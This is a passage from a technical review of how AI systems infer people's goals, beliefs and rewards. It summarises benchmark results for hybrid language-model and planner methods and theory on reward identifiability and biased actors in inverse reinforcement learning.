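| Llama 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
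| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |

The first two columns differ only in who applies Bayes' rule, so they show how much of the error comes from arithmetic. GPT-3.5's estimates for single actions gave a correlation of 0.62 when they were combined for it, but the agreement disappeared when it had to combine them itself. GPT-4o could do the arithmetic but needed the problem to be divided into steps. With a generic prompt, its correlation was only 0.26.

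That division is expensive. With 20 hypotheses and four moves, LAIP makes 80 separate requests to the language model.

LAIP also improved results on questions about people's goals in MMToM-QA, the benchmark about a person searching a home. GPT-4 (2023) answered 34.0 per cent correctly on its own and 67.5 per cent with LAIP, compared with 74.0 per cent for people. Accuracy rose most, from 2.7 to 80.4 per cent, on questions in which the person has just updated a belief. Each question has two options, so GPT-4 on its own had almost always chosen the wrong one on these. On questions about people with false beliefs, LAIP reached only 46.6 per cent, slightly below chance.

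In principle, LAIP doesn't need a fixed list of actions either. In one example, a woman has to guess a colleague's favourite food from four lunches. The colleague has Thai food once, but on the other days she is ill or has little choice. LAIP assigned a 37.1 per cent probability to Thai or Indian food, the colleague's two true preferences among the 20 hypotheses, compared with 4.7 per cent under direct prompting. Direct prompting favoured plain, cheap or comforting food, as if she had chosen freely every day. LAIP also gave Mexican food 14.5 per cent. This is a single example, so it can't show how often such guesses are right.

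### Letting the model choose what to infer

LAIP's designers decided in advance that the observer should infer preferences. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, leave that decision to the system as well. AutoToM starts with the fewest mental states that might answer the question, and the language model proposes values for them and estimates the probabilities that connect them. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable, such as a goal or a belief, or looks one step further back in the story. It scores each version by

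U = −H − α · n,

where H is the entropy of the answer (a measure of how uncertain it is), n is the number of mental variables and α is a small cost for each one.

In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes they are fresh. Its first model includes only what she saw and what she believes, and puts the probability at 50 per cent. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. Since she wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, she probably thinks they are fresh.

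GPT-4o averaged 63.4 per cent accuracy on its own and 80.9 per cent with AutoToM across five benchmarks of stories and household scenes. The average was 82.7 per cent when the researchers chose the variables by hand, so the automatic choice worked almost as well. A weakness of the scoring rule is that it rewards certainty whether or not the answer is correct. If the language model's probability estimates strongly favour a wrong answer, nothing prompts AutoToM to revise its model.

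### Letting the model write the rules

Both of these hybrids rely on the language model's estimate of how likely an action is. LIRAS, by Ying and colleagues, uses a planner for this instead. A vision-language model turns the instructions into formal rules for the world, then describes the actor's possible goals, the possible costs of its moves and what it can see. The model reads the picture one cell at a time. A program works out the moves by comparing successive pictures, and an extension of sequential inverse plan search calculates the probabilities.

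Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on three kinds of scene:

- In 78 food-truck scenes from Baker and colleagues' study, the observer rates the student's desires and beliefs.
- In 47 astronaut scenes, an astronaut crosses terrain of different colours on the way to a space station and can pick up care packages. The observer rates how costly each terrain is to cross and how valuable each package is.
- In 110 scenes based on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes with doors, keys and gems, the observer rates how likely each gem is to be the player's goal.

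The rules for the keys vary. In the simple version, a key opens one door of its own colour. In three other versions, a door needs two keys, a key can open any number of doors, or a key opens a door of a different colour. These three use pictures that also appear in the simple version, so only the written rules differ. A further version has two players who work together.

The table shows correlations with average human ratings. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025). In the "No planner" column, the same model received the rules and the grid that LIRAS had written but had to make the inference itself. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 dates from 2025.

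| Judgment | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | No planner | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, package values | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, terrain costs | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gems, simple rules | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
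| Gems, two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gems, different colours | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| Gems, two players | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

LIRAS was more consistent than o3, but o3 had the higher correlation in three of the nine rows, although the confidence intervals overlap in all three. Its clearest weakness was judging how much the astronaut valued the packages.

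In one maze, a change of rules shifted o3's ratings in the opposite direction from people's. The player takes a few steps up and then turns right, towards gem B and a distant blue key. Under the simple rules, people think B is the likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have fetched a nearer key on the left. If keys are reusable, the distant key can open both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's ratings changed as people's did, but o3 rated A and B about equally likely under the simple rules and favoured B when keys were reusable.

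For the gem scenes, Ying and colleagues also measured how well the average ratings from one half of their viewers correlated with those from the other half. These correlations were between 0.73 and 0.80, so LIRAS and o3 had little room to improve on most versions. Their scores could exceed the correlations between halves because the researchers compared LIRAS and o3 with the average of all viewers, which is less noisy than the average of half.

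LIRAS relies on researchers to include the size of the grid and a list of possible actions in its instructions, and it has to write new code until a version runs without errors. It also reads pictures one cell at a time, which works only if they divide neatly into cells.

### Training a model on a planner's judgments

In MindZero, Zhang and colleagues use the planner only during training, so the finished model can answer immediately. The actor moves around a 10 × 10 grid with up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. Its goal is to put two of the objects side by side, which it does by picking up the nearer one and carrying it to the other.

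During training, the model sees part of a path and names several possible goals, each with a probability. No one tells it the true goal. Its reward is

R = Σᵢ qᵢ log[P(actions | goal i) · P(goal i)] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability the model gave to goal *i*. The first sum is high if the model puts most of its probability on goals that were plausible to begin with and make the observed actions likely. In the gridworld, a planner calculates the likelihood of the actions and all goals have the same prior. The second part is the entropy of the model's answer, which rewards it for keeping several possibilities open.

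Suppose the model outputs two goals, each with a prior of 0.5, and the planner assigns the observed actions a probability of 0.09 under the first and 0.01 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the first goal has a posterior probability of 0.9. This posterior gets the highest reward, −3.00, compared with −3.10 for certainty about the first goal and −3.51 for an even split. Without the entropy term, certainty about the more probable goal would always get the highest reward. The formula also requires the two goals to be different, because naming the first one twice would get −2.41, more than the correct posterior does.

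For a fixed list of goals, the highest possible reward is

log Σᵢ P(actions | goal i) · P(goal i).

The model can therefore raise its reward further by finding goals that better explain the actions, so it can learn goal inference without labels.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the trained models with 300 two-choice questions about partial paths, such as which of two objects the actor would pick up next. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of models asked directly, the same models inside AutoToM, and the two models trained with MindZero. All of them date from 2025.

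| Model | Asked directly | With AutoToM | With MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.7 | 49.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3 | 52.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 39.3 | 44.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 57.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | 47.0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7 | – | – |

The paper reports that MindZero made the small models 2.1 to 2.5 times as accurate. Those ratios are high partly because the untrained models did worse than guessing, but an accuracy of 95 per cent is still a large improvement on the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Extra reasoning time hardly helped the general models. GPT-5.2 scored 50.7 per cent with and without it, and the large Qwen model rose only to 44.3 per cent.

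AutoToM did poorly here but helped on the household questions of MMToM-QA, where it raised GPT-5.2's score from 65.0 to 76.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 67.2 to 80.2. A likely reason is that an observer can use common sense to judge whether someone looking for a plate would open a kitchen cabinet, but has to compare distances around walls to judge whether an actor that wants the red block would step left. A planner makes that comparison exactly. AutoToM also received the grid as text and coordinates, while the models that were asked directly saw a picture.

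### Using the guesses to help

In the second gridworld test, a helper watches the actor and tries to speed up its task. At every step, the model has to name two of the 28 possible pairs of blocks and give each a probability. The helper then chooses the action with the best expected result, usually by going for the block that the actor will need second. Zhang and colleagues measure the speedup as

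(time alone / time with help) − 1.

With the two trained models, the speedups were 23.0 and 24.5 per cent, so the task took about a fifth less time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup, the same as a helper that guesses goals at random. Their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept turning round and did not pick up a block before the task ended. An observer that does better than chance on single questions, as Gemini 3 Flash did, can still be useless to a helper if its answers keep changing from one step to the next.

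The comparison isn't entirely fair to the general models. Only the trained models' prompt included the rule that the actor always picks up the nearer block first, which narrows down the goal. If the actor first picks up the block third nearest to its starting position, the other block must be one of the five further away, rather than any of the remaining seven. The general models also had to answer without extended reasoning, and the comparison left out Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them on the questions.

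A more basic limitation is that training and testing rely on the same assumptions about the actor. The planner that calculates the reward and the planner that moves the test actor both look for short paths, and the test actor follows the nearest-first rule stated in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues made the test actor less predictable by having it act randomly 15 per cent of the time, but random actions don't show what would happen if the actor preferred to fetch the further block first or always took a longer route along the wall. The sample is also small, with 20 test episodes, each run three times.

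### Helping people in a simulated home

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated home, where the actor might be laying a table or filling a dishwasher. Here a large language model judged both how likely the actions were and how plausible the goal was. Qwen3-4B (2025) gave a speedup of 2.3 per cent before training and 19.1 per cent after. This time the general models also helped, with speedups of 9.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 17.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

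One reason may be that the household system uses a separate algorithm to carry its guesses about the goal from one step to the next, which would make a single odd answer less likely to mislead the helper. The household goals are also more familiar than a pair of coloured blocks.

The researchers removed parts of the training reward to see which ones mattered. Without the entropy term, the speedup fell from 19.1 to 5.2 per cent, as one would expect if the model had learned to commit to a goal too early. Naming only one goal at a time reduced it to 10.3 per cent, and removing the prior reduced it to 17.0 per cent. The prior is meant to stop the model from inferring that the actor wants every object in the house, which would make almost any action look sensible.

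Twelve students then took the actor's place and carried out four household tasks on a computer, alone or with one of three helpers. The average speedup was 2.6 per cent with the untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7 per cent with the version trained by MindZero and 23.4 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.24) and describe their performance as comparable, but the data are too limited to establish that. The four task averages reproduce the published standard errors and, with a one-sided test, the p-value, so the comparison has only four data points. The gap between the two helpers ranged from 14 points in Gemini's favour to 8 in MindZero's. The improvement over the untrained model is easier to believe because MindZero scored higher on all four tasks.

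### Misreading the scene or drawing the wrong conclusion

When a vision-language model names the wrong goal, it may have misread the picture or reasoned badly from a correct reading. GPT-4o's errors on simple questions about GridToM's scenes suggest that misreading is common. Ying and colleagues asked two models to describe the maze in which the player walks up and then turns right. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the player moves down one square and then up one. GPT-4o wrote that the player picks up a blue key on the left, returns to the centre and collects another on the right.

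The LIRAS results without a planner help separate errors in reading a scene from errors in reasoning about it. In that condition, Gemini received a written version of each scene that was accurate enough for the planner to match human judgments well. If misreading had been the main problem, Gemini's answers should have improved a great deal. In the five gem tasks, its average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.23 to 0.37, while LIRAS reached 0.76. In the food-truck and astronaut scenes, the written version made almost no difference. Most of Gemini's errors therefore came from reasoning about the scenes.

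The closest test of newer models makes a similar separation for beliefs. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models, all from 2026, written histories of people working together in a house. They asked separately where things were, which facts each person had seen or heard, and what each person now believed. In another condition, they supplied the facts each person had learned and asked only about the beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct entries.

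| Model | Where things are | What each person has learned | Beliefs | Beliefs, with the facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.6 | 24.2 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3 | 42.3 | 62.8 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0 | 86.5 | 94.7 | 99.6 |

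All six models interpreted the scene well, so their mistakes about beliefs had other causes. Claude Opus 5.5 got 28.8 per cent of the beliefs wrong, but only 7.7 per cent when given a list of what each person had learned, so most of its errors came from failing to work out who knew what. The smallest Qwen model still got 40 per cent wrong with the list, so it also had trouble turning evidence into a belief. Gemini made hardly any mistakes.

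These models inferred beliefs from what people had seen and heard, and did not have to infer goals from movements. The results are evidence that some 2026 models can track what several people know in text, which GPT-4o often failed to do in GridToM. They don't show whether the same models could tell from half a path which object an actor wants.

A model that could describe a person's beliefs correctly also didn't always use them. Yin and colleagues asked where a particular person should go to fetch an object, based on what that person believed. Gemini answered 86.2 per cent of these questions correctly. In 26 of the 218 situations, it chose the wrong place even though it had described every belief correctly when asked about them separately. It made no mistakes when the question stated the beliefs.

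## Ambiguous rewards and actors that are not optimal

An observer can predict every move of an optimal actor and still be wrong about its rewards, because many reward functions produce the same optimal behaviour. If the actor isn't optimal, the observer also has to work out how the actor pursues its goals. Benchmarks with value-iteration actors mostly avoid both problems by design.

### Many rewards for one path

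The simplest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere, with no step cost. Every policy then earns zero return, so all policies are optimal, including one that walks straight to the orange object. Multiplying all rewards and step costs by the same positive number also doesn't change an optimal actor's path, as in the opening scene.

Researchers have known since the field began that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes how Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards make an observed policy optimal, assuming that rewards depend only on the state, and then chose the one that most clearly separates that policy from its alternatives. This excludes the all-zero reward, but Ng and Russell chose the rule themselves rather than deriving it from the behaviour.

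Potential-based shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. It gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero wherever the episode ends, and changes the rewards to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose three cells lie in a row. Cell 3 contains an object that gives a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, the discount is 1, and there is no time limit. Cell 2 has a potential of 1.5, and the other two cells have a potential of zero.

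| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | −0.01 | 1.49 |
| Cell 2 to the object in cell 3 | 0.99 | −0.51 |
| Cell 2 back to cell 1 | −0.01 | −1.51 |
| Standing still | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The best plan is still to walk to the object, even though the shaped rewards suggest an actor that loves cell 2 and dislikes the object. From cell 1, that walk earns 0.98 under both schemes. From cell 2, it earns 0.99 under the first scheme and −0.51 under the second. Every other route from cell 2 to the object also earns 1.5 less under the second scheme, so the differences between routes stay the same. An actor that waited in cell 2 would lose 0.01 per step forever, and one that left and came back would lose 0.02.

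The actor's mistakes don't resolve this ambiguity. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so a Boltzmann-rational actor also behaves identically under both schemes. An observer who knows β can infer the scale of the rewards from the mistakes, because an actor with larger rewards makes fewer of them.

### What a second map adds

Cao and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains for a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational actor, one that gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. If λ is the size of the bonus and π is the actor's policy, then every reward function of the form

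f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy, whatever numbers v(s) the observer picks for the states. An 11 × 11 maze with 117 non-final cells and five actions has 585 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 468 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so 117 remain free.

Watching the same actor in a different environment can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the observer of the three-cell row recorded the shaped rewards by cell and action, so that "right in cell 1" earns 1.49. On a second map, a wall separates cells 1 and 2, so an actor that tries to go right from cell 1 stays where it is. All its moves are equally useless under the original rewards, but the shaped rewards would make it push against the wall forever, earning 1.49 each time.

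Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in suitable cases, determines the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" means. The observer can't identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second could give the same shaped reward.

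The theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state, and estimating those probabilities would take far more data than a few paths. For strictly optimal actors, Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who showed that an observer can recover rewards that depend only on the state, up to their scale and an added constant, if the environments are suitably chosen.

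In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call the remaining ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the observer's question. Any reward function that fits will predict an optimal actor's choices on the map where the observer watched it, except where several actions are equally good, but it may not predict the actor's choices on a new map, as the wall example shows.

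### How benchmarks avoid the ambiguity

Rabinowitz and colleagues allow only a small family of rewards. The four object rewards sum to 1, which rules out the all-zero reward and rescaling. Every ordinary step has the same cost, which rules out the shaped rewards in the table. Shaping that gives all ordinary cells a potential of 0.2 would leave the step cost unchanged, but it would lower each of the four object rewards by 0.2, so they would no longer sum to 1.

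The maps vary, so actors with different rewards from this family eventually take different paths. The observer has even less to infer under the Dirichlet recipe, because nearly every actor it produces wants a single object.

A high score therefore shows that an observer can choose among the few kinds of reward the designer allowed, but not that it could recover a reward function without that restriction. For example, an actor might like walking beside walls or avoid a particular corridor, and neither preference is among the allowed kinds. A Bayesian observer with the designer's list of hypotheses would have to attribute this actor's detours to a preference for an object or to noise.

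### Separating preferences from the way an actor pursues them

So far, the observer has known how the actor turns rewards into moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what it can infer without that knowledge. They describe an actor as a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Value iteration is one planner, and a rule that always makes the worst possible move is another. Their argument goes as follows:

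1. An observer can learn at most the actor's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the policy perfectly, so more data would not help.
2. Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and outputs the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
3. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another has a planner that cares only about the next reward, and a reward of 1 for whichever move the actor really makes. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and these add only a few lines of code to that.
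4. Every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If the actor maximises its rewards, its behaviour also fits an actor that minimises the negative of those rewards.
5. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the actor's biases in detail.

The actor in the opening scene might therefore want orange, or it might hate orange and always do what it likes least. It might also have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. Observing the actor on more maps can resolve the ambiguity caused by shaping, but not this one, because the routine could specify what the actor does on every map.

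The second and fourth steps have very short proofs. The third depends on how one measures simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that describes the explanation, but someone could invent a programming language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

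The last step is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is about people. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and they may change their minds.

The fifth step is false for a value-iteration actor. A few lines of code and four object rewards describe the actor completely, so the true explanation is about as short as the absurd ones. Simplicity still can't identify the true explanation, because its opposite is equally short.

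### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the absurd explanations survive even when simplicity is measured differently, for instance by counting a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the rewards separately doesn't help either, since each absurd explanation keeps one of the two trivial.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people want or how rational they are. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. People constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. A goal-inference benchmark also relies on them. For example, a Bayesian observer that assumes actors are Boltzmann-rational rules out an actor that tries to get the worst result.

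Another approach, proposed in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to learn how behaviour relates to rewards directly from tasks where the actor's rewards are known, then use this to infer unknown rewards from behaviour. This is straightforward in a simulator, but with people, the reward labels have to be reliable and people have to behave in the same way when the task changes.

An actor's internal workings can also be evidence of its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing. One possible program for Alice estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she is likely to win. Another estimates them from her opponent's behaviour and calls if she is likely to lose. Both call in this hand, but anyone who can read the program and knows what its variables stand for can tell which goal Alice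 has. A benchmark's designer can inspect every scripted or planned actor in this way, but nobody can do the same for a person.

An observer such as ToMnet doesn't face this ambiguity in the same form, because it predicts behaviour without splitting it into rewards and a planner. The ambiguity is harder to avoid for a helper, which might mistake an actor that wants the orange object for one that hates it and plans badly. The helper would predict the same moves under either interpretation, but the mistaken one would lead it to take the object away.

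### Actors with false beliefs and changing plans

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add specific departures from optimality to the observer's model. Their actors walk around a grid of streets to find a restaurant. They may be wrong about which restaurants are open, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward *d* steps away counts for only

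1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets how strongly the actor prefers earlier rewards.

This kind of discounting can reverse an actor's preference along the way. Suppose k = 1, a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a doughnut shop is worth 6. At the start, the shop is five steps away and has a discounted value of 6/6 = 1, while the café is seven steps away and has a discounted value of 10/8 = 1.25, so the actor sets out for the café. Four steps later, the shop's value is 6/2 = 3 and the café's is 10/4 = 2.5, so the actor stops for a doughnut. With an ordinary discount γ, the ratio of the two values would be the same at every step, so the actor would not change its mind.

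Evans and colleagues call an actor naive if it doesn't foresee this reversal. A sophisticated actor foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their observer considers both types and actors that don't discount, and jointly infers the actor's type, preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting and amount of noise.

Several explanations often fit the same behaviour. An actor that takes a longer route with a closed noodle shop on it may be avoiding doughnuts, or it may want noodles and not know that the shop is closed. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of two such paths in their own words. The participants cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the paths only for a narrow range of preferences.

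In the last experiment, an actor chose doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The model put the probability that it preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people, 27 thought the actor preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the model. It does show that many people don't assume an actor prefers whatever it chooses most often. The study has no true rewards to compare with, so it can test only whether the model's inferences match people's.

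### Learning an actor's biases

Evans and colleagues had to write each bias into the model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the actor's planner from data. The tests used random 14 × 14 gridworlds in which seven cells have positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes fail.

Shah and colleagues built six kinds of actor. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive, one sophisticated), and one looked only a few steps ahead. Of the other two, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated it. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve actors in all.

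To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers assumed that an actor plans in the same way in similar mazes. They then tried two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.
- **The actor is close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate simulated optimal actors. It then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together, to fit 8,000 policies with unknown rewards.

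For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to assume that every actor was optimal, or that every actor was Boltzmann-rational. They also tried an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned when it acted on the inferred rewards. The table averages the results over the actors with and without noise.

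| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimal actors | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network assumes Boltzmann-rational actors | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, actor close to optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal actors | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption, mostly because of the noisy actors. For actors without noise, assuming optimality worked as well as learning the planner, even though five of the six had a bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that such an actor usually still ends up at the best cell, and an observer that identifies that cell can earn nearly the full reward by going there and staying.

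The clearest sign that a network learned a bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. When some rewards were known, the learned planner earned 98.5 per cent for naive discounters and 98.8 per cent for sophisticated ones, while the network that assumed Boltzmann-rational actors earned 77.3 and 74.5 per cent.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. They base this on the optimal actor, for which the exact planner earned 98.1 per cent and the learned planners between 86 and 89 per cent. But for the actor whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent, while both learned planners earned more than 91 per cent.

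The experiment also supports the impossibility argument. When the researchers skipped the training on optimal actors and had no known rewards, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, earning 2.6 per cent on average. The network then had no information to distinguish an actor maximising its rewards from one minimising the negative of those rewards.

### When mistakes reveal more

A biased actor's reward can be easier to infer than an optimal actor's. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, produced biased actors by changing one part of the Bellman update at a time. For example, an optimistic actor overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one runs only a few sweeps of value iteration. The observer was given the exact bias and calculated the posterior over possible rewards.

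In small random decision processes, every bias but one had at least one setting that made the observer's inferences more accurate than for a fully rational actor. The exception was a bias that shrinks large rewards and can weigh losses more heavily than gains. Results were similar in a 5 × 5 gridworld of slippery ice with holes and two reward cells, each worth between 0 and 4.

In this grid, for example, a rational actor always goes around a hole to a cell worth 4, whether the nearer cell is worth 0 or 1, so its path doesn't reveal the nearer cell's value. The path of an actor that plans only five steps ahead does reveal it, because that actor goes to the nearer cell if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0.

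Chan and colleagues measure how much a policy reveals about an actor's reward function by the mutual information between the rewards and the policy, which is the most an observer could learn from the policy. They prove that in some cases a rational policy reveals nothing about the reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational policy identifies it exactly. They also tested a simulated driver that could have any of four reward functions. When the driver planned three steps ahead, inferring its reward function from its behaviour gave an average loss of 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four options to two. When it planned seven steps ahead, the loss was 1.38, about the same as guessing.

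These gains depend on knowing the bias, and Chan and colleagues picked the most informative setting for each bias. When the observer wrongly assumed that actors were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than its starting guess.

An observer that is wrong about how an actor plans can do worse than one that never watches it. In the seven-cell corridor from earlier sections, with the same rewards and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the actor starts in cell 2 and prefers B but plans only three steps ahead. B is four steps away, so the actor doesn't take B's reward into account and walks to A. An observer that assumes a Boltzmann-rational actor with β = 100 expects an actor that prefers B to almost never step onto A. It therefore becomes nearly certain that the actor prefers A, and its logarithmic loss is about 94, compared with 0.69 if it had not watched the actor at all.

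Shah and colleagues' results look much milder. A planner using rewards inferred under the Boltzmann assumption still earned about 80 per cent of the maximum reward. The difference is partly due to scoring, since the logarithmic loss penalises an observer for being confident and wrong, while their measure requires only that the inferred rewards lead a planner to good cells.

An approximate model of the actor's bias can be enough to improve on the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, Chan and colleagues' observer did better than it did under that assumption when it was given the type of bias but not its strength. The same was true when its model confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a limited number of steps ahead and discounting future rewards steeply.

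### How wrong the model can be

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, so it matters how much error an observer can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates this question from the more common effort to make the models more accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends that work. For the standard models, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational actors, it gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the model before the observer draws faulty conclusions about the reward.

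Some errors in an observer's assumptions about an actor are mild. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an observer that assumes the wrong noise level for an actor similar to the one Cao and colleagues studied. The observer recovers the true rewards multiplied by a constant. If the actor's β is 20 and the observer assumes 10, the inferred rewards are twice the true ones, but their order is correct. In a benchmark that fixes the scale of the rewards, the observer can't rescale them, so the error affects its confidence instead.

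Wrong assumptions about a learning actor can also matter less over time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an actor that repeatedly chooses among four options with unknown payoffs. The observer misjudged how uncertain the actor was at the start. The observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, as the actor's experience came to matter more than its initial beliefs.

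More data doesn't correct a persistent bias. In the corridor, every further walk to A would make the observer more certain of the wrong preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when an actor doesn't follow the assumed model, its method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the actor's own. A precise estimate therefore doesn't show that the model was right.

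### Learning one policy per goal

*GRAIL* trains a separate policy for each candidate goal to imitate recordings of actors pursuing that goal, including any detours and habits. It therefore does not have to assume a planner. To recognise a goal from a new path, it picks the goal whose policy predicts the observed moves with the smallest average squared error.

The paper tests three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning directly learns which move the actor made in each state. The other two, GAIL and AIRL, also let the policy act in the environment and train a second network to distinguish its behaviour from the actor's recorded behaviour. The baseline is Amado and colleagues' Q-learning method, which learns to reach each goal efficiently without data from the actor.

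In the first MiniGrid test, the actor preferred one of the equally short routes to each goal. It went north and then east to reach the upper right corner, but east and then south to reach the lower right one. Given 20 to 40 per cent of a path, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F-score, while the baseline scored between about 0.3 and 0.5.

The test is very easy for an observer that has seen the actor before, because the first move reveals the goal. The baseline should also have recognised the northward start, since no shortest route to the lower corner begins that way. The paper's training record suggests that the baseline mostly went east first for both goals during training, so incomplete learning probably explains part of its low score.

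Two further tests varied the number of goals. The actors took the shortest path in one test, and in the other they followed the same path but made unnecessary turns before every action. The table gives the F-scores after 30 per cent of the path.

| Actors | Goals | Q-learning baseline | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With unnecessary turns | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| With unnecessary turns | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
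| With unnecessary turns | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
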